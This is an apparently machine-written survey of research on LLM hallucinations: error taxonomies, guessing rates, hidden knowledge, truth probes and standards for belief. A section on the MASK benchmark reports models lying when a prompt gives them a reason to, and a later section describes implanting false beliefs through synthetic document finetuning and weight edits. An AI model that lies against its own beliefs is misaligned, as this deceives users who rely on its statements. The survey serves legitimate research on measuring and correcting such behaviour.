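| Responses | WACK | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Right six times, then wrong after an altered prompt | HK+ | Semantic illusion if the altered prompt counts as the original, otherwise correct |
| First response wrong, some of the other five right | Left out | Semantic illusion |
| Wrong six times, right under one paraphrase | HK− | Semantic illusion |
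| Never right, "I don't know" under one paraphrase | HK− | Expressed uncertainty |
| Never right and never in doubt | HK− | Confabulation |

HK− covers three of Kim and colleagues' labels, which helps explain why WACK attributes so many more errors to missing knowledge. The two studies also used partly different questions and models, so the rules may not explain the whole difference.

### How often a guess succeeds

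A right answer is weak evidence of knowledge if the model had many chances to guess it. If each guess has probability p of being right and the model makes n independent guesses, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Chance per guess | At least one right in 6 | In 10 | In 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 10% | 26% |
| 5% | 26% | 40% | 79% |
| 20% | 74% | 89% | more than 99% |

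A 5% chance is realistic for questions with a limited range of plausible answers, such as a person's occupation or nationality. If a model had no information about 100 people, then under the rule of one right answer, it would count as knowing the fact for 40 of them after ten tries and 79 after thirty. The name of an obscure person is much harder to guess. Models also often repeat the same wrong answer, so the tries are not fully independent and the real figures would be lower.

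Kim and colleagues did check whether the paraphrases helped the model. For each one, they compared the log probability of the gold answer given the paraphrase with its log probability given the original question:

ΔI = log P(A | V) − log P(A | Q)

Here A is the gold answer, V the paraphrase and Q the original question. The differences were centred near zero for both semantic illusions and confabulations. This is good evidence that the paraphrases did not leak hints, but the model could still have guessed the right answer by luck, without any hint.

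As they added paraphrases, the share of confabulations that became semantic illusions levelled off at between 18% and 24%. If the model had an independent 5% chance of answering correctly under each new wording, going from 10 to 30 paraphrases would have converted about 64% of the confabulations. So either the right answers must mostly be harder to guess than that, or the model must keep repeating its errors.

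The median success rates support the same conclusion, at least for half of the questions. Gemma's median of 17% is about 5 right answers out of 30. If each guess had a 5% chance of being right, the model would get five or more right only 1.6% of the time, so guessing at that rate doesn't explain the typical semantic illusion. It could easily explain the questions with only one right answer, which Kim and colleagues also label semantic illusions. A 15% or 20% chance of guessing right could explain the typical case too.

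Researchers could directly measure how often the model gets the right answer by luck. For each question, they would choose a plausible wrong answer in advance, such as another occupation, and count how often the model gives it. If the model answers "architect" for Scott McGrew as often as "journalist", then an occasional "journalist" is not evidence that it knows his occupation.

WACK's rule of six right answers out of six rules out this kind of luck. A model with a 5% chance of guessing right each time would pass once in 64 million times. *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025) applies the same reasoning to multiple-choice tests and puts the chance of ten right answers in ten random guesses at about one in ten million. But a model's guesses may not be random. A model that answers "Pacific Ocean" to every question about the location of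 a trench will be right six times out of six whenever the trench is in the Pacific.

The strict rule also means that WACK provides no evidence about the questions in the middle, where corrections are hardest to judge. *MSQA* (2026), which uses a multilingual set of factual questions, shows how many questions can fall in the middle. It samples up to 32 responses per question and scores each model once on its best response and once on its worst. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best response scored well above a single sample and there was a wide gap between best and worst, but a user sees only one response and can't tell which kind it is.

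Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, chose a rule between these extremes. They count a fact as available only if the model correctly answers both the original question and an independent paraphrase. Eight small models passed this test on 1.5% to 20.9% of 1,500 questions. Dutta and colleagues note that identifying an internal representation of a fact requires evidence beyond a pass.

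### Facts that stronger models store but do not recall

The models discussed so far are small, but *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tests 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The paper distinguishes between a fact a model has encoded and one it knows.

To test encoding, they give the model the Wikipedia text that leads up to the fact, about 116 words on average, and have it complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact. The fact counts as encoded if, on either task, more than half of the gradable responses out of eight are right. To count as known, the fact has to pass the same majority test on each of four questions, two with the object as the answer and two with the subject, in different wordings. For example, a model might have to say where Oasis played their first gig and which band played its first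 gig at the Boardwalk club.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 26% to 34% without reasoning first. When they could write out intermediate reasoning, which Calderon and colleagues call thinking, the failures fell to 11% or 12%. In models built for thinking, it recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were encoded but not known, and at most 20% of those that were not encoded. The difference suggests that thinking mainly helps a model recall facts it has already encoded. On these facts, missing knowledge explains only a small part of the strongest models' errors.

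The passage in the encoding test narrows down the possible answers, although Calderon and colleagues tried to choose facts that nobody could guess from it. Under Kim and colleagues' rules, the passage would count as added information. Completing a Wikipedia paragraph correctly shows that a model can reproduce the fact in that setting, which is a weaker achievement than answering a user's question. Wikipedia is also unusually well represented in training data, so the share of encoded facts is probably lower for other subjects.

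The wording of a question can decide whether it ends up on a list of hallucinations, even if wording has no effect on average. Calderon and colleagues compared questions close to Wikipedia's own phrasing with more natural ones, and none of 104 statistical tests showed a significant difference. This seems to contradict the studies of rewording, but the tests compared overall distributions of scores. If a rewording turns 50 right answers wrong and 50 wrong answers right, the distribution stays about the same, although 100 answers have changed.

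The direction of the question mattered more. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts when the question asked for the object and 74% when it was reversed to ask for the subject. In a multiple-choice test, the reversed questions were no harder than the others. Models may therefore fail some of the reversed questions in HalluEditBench because they cannot produce an answer that they could pick from a list.

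### What each label implies for the correction

For an HK+ error, the first thing to try is changing the prompt or removing whatever caused the mistake. Dutta and colleagues contradicted a model's correct answers over up to four turns of conversation, and Llama 3.2 3B accepted a false answer for 300 of 313 facts. In a later controlled test on 46 such cases, it answered correctly 16 times with the whole conversation in the prompt, and 42 times when the earlier conversation contained only the original question and a neutral acknowledgement. The improvement was not statistically reliable for the Qwen and DeepSeek models they tested. For Llama, editing the weights would have been the wrong remedy, because the misleading conversation was the problem.

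*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) describes HK+ errors in which a model gives a false answer with high certainty although it can answer correctly. A filter that checks only low-confidence answers would miss these errors.

How to treat a semantic illusion depends on how often the right answer appears. If it appears in most responses, asking several times and taking the most common answer will usually work. If it appears in 5 out of 30 and the other 25 all name Ilya Sutskever, voting gives the wrong answer. Someone would have to recognise the right answer, and a person who can do that could put the fact in the prompt instead. Having the model think longer is worth trying here, since it helped the stronger models recall facts they had encoded.

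Correcting HK− errors and confabulations usually requires new information, supplied through the prompt, a search or an edit. Of the methods that Kim and colleagues tested, only the three that use outside knowledge corrected a substantial share of confabulations, about 20%. That is still low, and they suggest the reason is that the added text often did not contain the missing fact. For example, a model trained before May 2024 needs to be told about Pachocki's appointment, which a general article on OpenAI may not mention.

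Fine-tuning a model on many unknown facts can make it less accurate on facts it already knew. When Gekhman and colleagues trained a model only on Unknown facts until it had learned them all, its accuracy on HighlyKnown facts fell to 55.8%, compared with 95.6% when they stopped early. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy on such facts to about 80%. Self-distillation, which also trains the model to stay close to its earlier outputs, kept it at about 92%.

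Where a model expresses uncertainty, the cheapest improvement is to let it abstain, although this supplies no correct answer.

For a test of knowledge editing, the success rate before the edit is more useful than any of these labels. HalluEditBench can include a question because of a single wrong answer, whether the unedited model gets it right in 5 of 30 rewordings or in none. If the edited model then answers 20 of the 30 rewordings correctly, the edit has added 15 right answers in the first case and 20 in the second.

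## What internal states can show about a model's beliefs

Counting right answers over many rewordings of a question shows how reliably a model answers it, but not whether the model believed the wrong answer it gave first. A person who believes that Ilya Sutskever is OpenAI's chief scientist would name him when asked, address a letter for the chief scientist to him, and deny that Jakub Pachocki has the job. A model can produce "Ilya" just because that token is the most probable one after a particular prompt. The answer would express a belief only if something inside the model marked the claim as true and also influenced its other answers.

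An edit meant to correct an error can change a model's output without changing any such internal state. The model may then give the new answer to one question but still rely on the old one when answering others.

### Whether a language model can believe anything

Some researchers doubt that a language model can have beliefs. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) quote Murray Shanahan's argument that a bare language model knows nothing because "all it does, at a fundamental level, is sequence prediction". They reply that this confuses what a system was trained to do with how it does it. Natural selection favoured humans who left more descendants, and in the process humans also evolved to track the truth about many things. A model might likewise predict text better if it represents which claims are true.

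The reply shows only that models could have beliefs, and Herrmann and Levinstein accept that models may turn out to have none. A model must also predict the many false things people write, so tracking the truth would help with only part of its task.

Economists can find out which of two claims a person thinks more likely by offering a dollar if one of them is true and letting the person choose which. This doesn't work on a model, which can't spend the dollar. But researchers can read and alter every internal state of an open model, so Herrmann and Levinstein propose looking there for a representation of truth. They set four conditions, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

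- Accuracy: what researchers read from the representation should be mostly right on facts the model ought to know, such as whether Paris is in France.
- Coherence: if the representation marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark "Paris is not in France" as false, and rewording a claim should make no difference.
- Uniformity: the same way of reading the representation should work for cities, numbers and people.
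- Use: the model should rely on the representation when it works out what to write. Researchers can test this by switching the internal state from "true" to "false" and checking whether the model's answers get worse.

High accuracy alone doesn't show that a classifier has detected a model's beliefs. Azaria and Mitchell trained a classifier that accurately predicted from a model's internal states whether statements were true, but their statements contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated statements, accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The classifier had probably learned some other property that correlated with truth in the original statements. Most true statements in such datasets are, for example, also widely believed and easy to check online.

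Use is the hardest condition to test because better information would help both a model that aims to tell the truth and one that aims to deceive, and the two would write different things.

### One believer or many speakers

Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how a model's beliefs should change over time, which is the main question for corrections. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) take up this question in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* and list twelve unsolved problems. One is that a model learns from text by many authors who disagree. They draw on Jacob Andreas's view that the model imitates whichever author the prompt suggests, and that "beliefs exist only for individual agents being modeled in context". On this view, the model would answer "Ilya Sutskever" when the prompt reads like a 2023 news article and "Jakub Pachocki" when it reads like a 2026 one, without contradicting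 itself. An edit does not specify which author's belief it should change, which could be one reason edits fail to carry over to other wordings.

Later stages of training reward a model for truthful and consistent answers, and some philosophers argue that this is enough for a model to have beliefs. Hase and colleagues think nobody knows how much such training achieves. So if an edited model contradicts itself, the cause may be the edit, the model's general inability to stay consistent, or its imitation of different authors. Asking the unedited model equally varied questions about facts it learned in training would help separate the effect of the edit from the other two causes.

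Even a perfectly rational believer can't always work out what follows from a new fact. Someone who learns only that Pachocki is now chief scientist can't tell whether Sutskever resigned, changed roles or died. In an example from Hase and colleagues, learning that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots leaves open whether both are American, both Canadian or both something else. A test that accepts only one conclusion may therefore mark a reasonable answer as wrong.

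To get around this, they trained a language model from scratch on sentences about an artificial world in which they could calculate the right conclusions. In that world, for instance, people who had studied at a particular place were more likely to have certain occupations. After editing the model to give it a new fact, they compared its probabilities with those of an ideal reasoner who had seen the same sentences and the same fact. The edited model's probabilities for related facts consistently differed from the ideal reasoner's. Pretraining may be part of the reason, because predicting a fixed body of text does not teach a model to revise what it has learned.

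A model can also express confidence through the probability it gives an answer or through the words it writes. It can give "Jakub Pachocki" a probability of 80%, or it can write "Jakub Pachocki, I am 80% sure" with a probability near 100%. An edit that raises the probability of the name may leave the stated confidence unchanged.

Hase and colleagues also recommend testing edits on a model's known errors. They cite an earlier finding that inserting a falsehood is easier than correcting a model's mistake, which suggests that results on counterfactual edits overstate how well the methods correct errors.

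### How a probe works and what a control must rule out

Most attempts to read truth from internal states use a probe, a small classifier trained on those states. Researchers collect statements labelled true or false, run the model on each, and save its internal state h at one layer, often at the last token. They then choose weights w and a constant b so that

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

is close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones. The language model itself does not change. Finally, they test the probe on statements it has not seen.

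If a probe passes this test, a weighted sum of the numbers in h can separate the two groups. The separation may be unrelated to the facts the model has learned, so researchers need controls for at least three other explanations.

A probe's accuracy can reflect information that is also available in the visible text. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a probe chose one of four sampled answers to each of 39 questions. It picked a correct answer 34 times, compared with 23 expected by chance. But a selector that used only visible features, such as the answer's length and whether it had a final-answer line, was right 35 times. Most groups of four included an answer with no readable result, and avoiding it was often enough to get a correct one.

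The second is the difficulty of the question. Any model can detect that a question is about an obscure person, and obscure questions produce more errors. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) proposes controlling for this by training a second probe on a different model's internal states as it reads the same questions. If the second probe predicts the first model's errors equally well, the signal comes from the question and not from anything found only in the first model.

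The third is that the information may already be in the model's output probabilities. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered "YES" every time. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with a score of 0.964, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The output probabilities also differed: "YES" beat "NO" by a wider margin when the conclusion was valid, and ranking the conclusions by that margin alone scored 0.887. Moving the cut-off between the two answers raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. In an eight-billion-parameter model of the same family, the probe scored 0.989 and the margin 0.980, so the probe added almost nothing.

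Villuri and colleagues also checked that the probe could fail. They described an ant's moves on a grid and asked the model whether the ant ended at a given position. If the probe had scored well on paths too long for the model to follow, it would have been detecting something other than the model's knowledge. On those paths, the probe scored 0.58 and the margin 0.54.

These controls are relevant to the classifiers that Simhi and colleagues trained to sort answers into correct, HK+ (wrong despite having the knowledge) and HK− (wrong from lacking it). They used up to 1,000 answers of each kind, 70% of them for training, and gave the classifiers the model's internal state at the last token of the answer. Guessing would be right 33% of the time. The classifiers were right about 50% of the time in three of the prompt settings, and 60% to 70% of the time when false answers came before the question.

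That result is modest, because a classifier that recognised one kind perfectly and guessed between the other two would score 67%, and HK− questions may be recognisable just because they are obscure. A better test of hidden knowledge compares HK+ errors with correct answers, since the model can answer both sets of questions. Classifiers did better than chance in this comparison too, and for some models and settings they did so using the state at the end of the question, before the model had answered.

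Classifiers trained on the model's own HK+ errors also beat those trained on wrong answers a model wrote on request. When two models' lists of HK+ errors were combined, only about 10% to 36% of the questions appeared on both lists. A probe therefore needs training data from the model it will be used on, just as an edit needs that model's own errors.

### Right answers that a model ranks first but never gives

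A probe that detects wrong answers may be picking up only the model's uncertainty, and knowing that "BMW" is wrong is different from knowing what is right. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, therefore measured knowledge by ranking. For each question, they paired every correct candidate answer with every incorrect one and counted how often the correct one scored higher:

K = correctly ranked pairs / all pairs

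They calculated K for scores based on the model's output probabilities and for a probe that read the model's internal state after a question and a candidate answer. They say the model has hidden knowledge if the probe's K is higher than that of every output-based score.

One question was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The table shows the scores for Gemma 2 9B.

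| Candidate | Correct? | Probability of generating it | Probability of judging it true | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

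Gekhman and colleagues tested three models with seven to nine billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers per question and added the gold answer if the model had not produced it. The probe's K was on average 40% higher than the best output-based score (57% higher for Gemma and 14% for Llama). In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the gold answer above every wrong one even though the model never generated it in 1,000 attempts.

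A badly placed cut-off, like the one in the "YES" experiment, can't explain this gap, because moving a cut-off doesn't change the order of the answers. Luck could explain some of the 9%. In the Volvo example, a random ordering of the six candidates would rank both correct answers above the other four one time in 15. The gold answer was also the only candidate in these cases that came from a database rather than the model, so the probe might have ranked it highly because of its form. Adding a wrong name from the same database and counting how often the probe ranks it first would measure both effects.

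The hidden knowledge is also hard to exploit. Picking the candidate answer with the highest probe score raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the gold answer had always been among the candidates, but guaranteeing that requires already knowing the answer.

Calderon and colleagues suggest that such knowledge may not be hidden, because another prompt might bring it out. Gekhman and colleagues used one wording per question, so they could not test this. Calderon and colleagues found that the strongest models had stored facts about obscure subjects almost as often as facts about popular ones, but the gap in recall often exceeded 25 percentage points. That fits the idea that many of these errors are failures of recall. The two studies are not directly comparable, because outside researchers can't train probes on closed models such as GPT-5.

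### Signals for known and unknown names

A model's internal states also seem to reflect whether it recognises a name. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called a name known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then looked for components of the internal states that respond to one group and not the other, using sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break an internal state down into a few components from a large dictionary. One component responded to "Michael Jordan" and another to the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

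Changing these components changed the model's behavior. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the "unknown" component in the 2-billion-parameter chat model, it declined to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown names. Removing that component's direction from the weights sharply reduced refusals. Strengthening the "known" component led the model to invent an answer about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist. The effects were weaker in two larger models. These results are direct evidence that the model uses these components, and most probing studies lack such evidence.

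The components show whether a model recognises a name, not whether it believes a particular claim about the thing named. OpenAI is a very familiar name, so a model with an outdated answer about OpenAI's chief scientist would probably show the "known" signal and answer without expressing doubt. Ferrando and colleagues also found a component related to uncertainty, which separated wrong answers from right ones with a score of 0.73, where guessing would score 0.5.

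### False beliefs and false statements

A model may also state something false even though it answers correctly when asked neutrally. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test to distinguish this from a false belief. It defines a model's belief as the answer the model gives consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it to deceive.

For example, the claim that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% is true, since the rate was 11.4%. Ren and colleagues test what a model believes about the claim by asking about it neutrally three times, adding two related questions if the claim has a yes-or-no answer. If the answers conflict, they count the model as having no belief. They also use a separate prompt to give the model a reason to say something false. If the model consistently answers that the rate was above 5% but writes a press statement that puts it below,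 they count the statement as a lie. If it says "below" in both places, they count it as honest but with a false belief. If it consistently answers "below" but writes "above", they count the statement as a lie even though it is true.

Grok 2 lied in 63.0% of 1,500 examples and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. Both are older models, so their rates are weak evidence about current models. The automatic scoring matched the researchers' labels in 86.4% of 150 sampled examples. GPT-4o's later answers about whether it had lied matched the scoring in 83.6% of cases.

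If a model gives a fact correctly when asked neutrally but lies about it under another prompt, the lie counts as a hallucination under the non-factual definition. Editing the fact into the model would be the wrong remedy because the model already has it. Error lists collected with plain questions, such as HalluEditBench, mostly avoid this problem.

The test uses a much weaker idea of belief than Herrmann and Levinstein do. It requires consistent answers but no evidence about internal states, so a stock guess the model always repeats would count as a belief. On the view that models imitate speakers, a false statement may also belong to a character rather than to the model, as when a prompt tells the model to act as a company's spokesperson.

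### How deeply a model holds an implanted fact

Researchers can apply similar standards to a model after an edit. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested whether an implanted fact affects related tasks and survives challenges, and whether the model represents it internally like facts it learned in pretraining. They implanted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. The claims ranged from plausible news events to gravity following an inverse cube law.

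They compared three methods. The first put a persuasive text in the prompt. The second, AlphaEdit, edited the model's weights in a similar way to ROME. The third, synthetic document finetuning (SDF), trained the model on 40,000 invented documents, including articles and textbook passages, in which the claim was true, mixed with as many ordinary web pages.

One claim was that people normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. A model that had absorbed this should use 450°F when it writes code for a smart oven, or give different safety advice for bakeries. Models edited with AlphaEdit mostly failed such tests. Prompted models and SDF models passed for most claims, but many prompted models dropped the claim when another model argued against it or when they were told to reason from first principles. SDF models usually kept it, and longer reasoning before the answer made almost no difference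 to them.

The least plausible claims stayed fragile even with SDF. The model that was taught the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to find mistakes in a text that stated it. Researchers who used only one of these tasks would have reached opposite conclusions depending on which one they chose.

The edits account for less of the result on claims about events after the model's training data ended. The real events were surprising, so the unedited model already favoured many of the false versions.

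A standard truth probe, trained on general knowledge, classified most claims implanted by prompting or synthetic document finetuning as true and the facts they replaced as false. But prompted models often abandoned those claims under pressure, so a "true" reading may reflect only what the current prompt presents as true and does not show that the model holds the claim firmly.

Slocum and colleagues then trained a stricter probe to look for any difference between implanted falsehoods and true statements, including true statements they had implanted in the same way. It caught most of the falsehoods, but it missed all the SDF claims about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. They caution that a difference between two kinds of statement does not prove disbelief. The invented documents used more words for surprise than ordinary web text, and the probe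 may have detected this.

The study tested planted errors rather than repairs, but the same tests would work on verified hallucinations if researchers also ran them before the edit. If a model gives up the answer "Ilya Sutskever" when first challenged and never uses it in other tasks, the edit had no deep belief to correct.

### One question, three different answers

The Volvo question shows how to combine these kinds of evidence. Gemma's most probable answer was "BMW", and the probe ranked "Volvo Buses" first. Suppose that a researcher also asks the question in ten other wordings, without hinting at the answer by mentioning a bus, and that the model answers "Volvo Cars", a different company from Volvo Buses, six times and "BMW" four times.

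| Evidence | Answer | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken answer | BMW | The model gives a user who asks this question a false answer | Whether it would say the same under another wording |
| Majority over paraphrases | Volvo Cars | The model is unreliable on this fact, and a new wording will probably bring another wrong answer | Whether it has stored the right answer |
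| Probe | Volvo Buses | The internal states may help tell the right answer from the other candidates | Whether the model uses that information |

Whatever the probe result, the first two rows are enough to add the question to a list of verified hallucinations, with a pre-edit success rate of zero out of ten.

The evidence does not show that the model believed BMW makes the B58. It gave that answer in fewer than half of the rewordings, and the MASK rule treats conflicting answers as a lack of belief. The probe does not show that the model believed the right answer, "Volvo Buses", either. The probe ranked that answer highest but scored it only 0.465, so a cut-off of 0.5 would have classified it as wrong.

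The researcher could test whether the model uses the information the probe detects by shifting the internal state in the probe's "true" direction while the model processes the answer "Volvo Buses". They would then check whether the model is more likely to accept that answer than after a random shift of the same size. To test whether "BMW" was a belief, they could ask which country the Volvo B58's manufacturer comes from. "Germany" would suggest that the error affects more than the original question. "Sweden" would be harder to interpret, because the model could infer it from the word "Volvo" alone. Asking the same question about an invented model, such as a "Volvo Q73", would show how often the name alone produces that answer.
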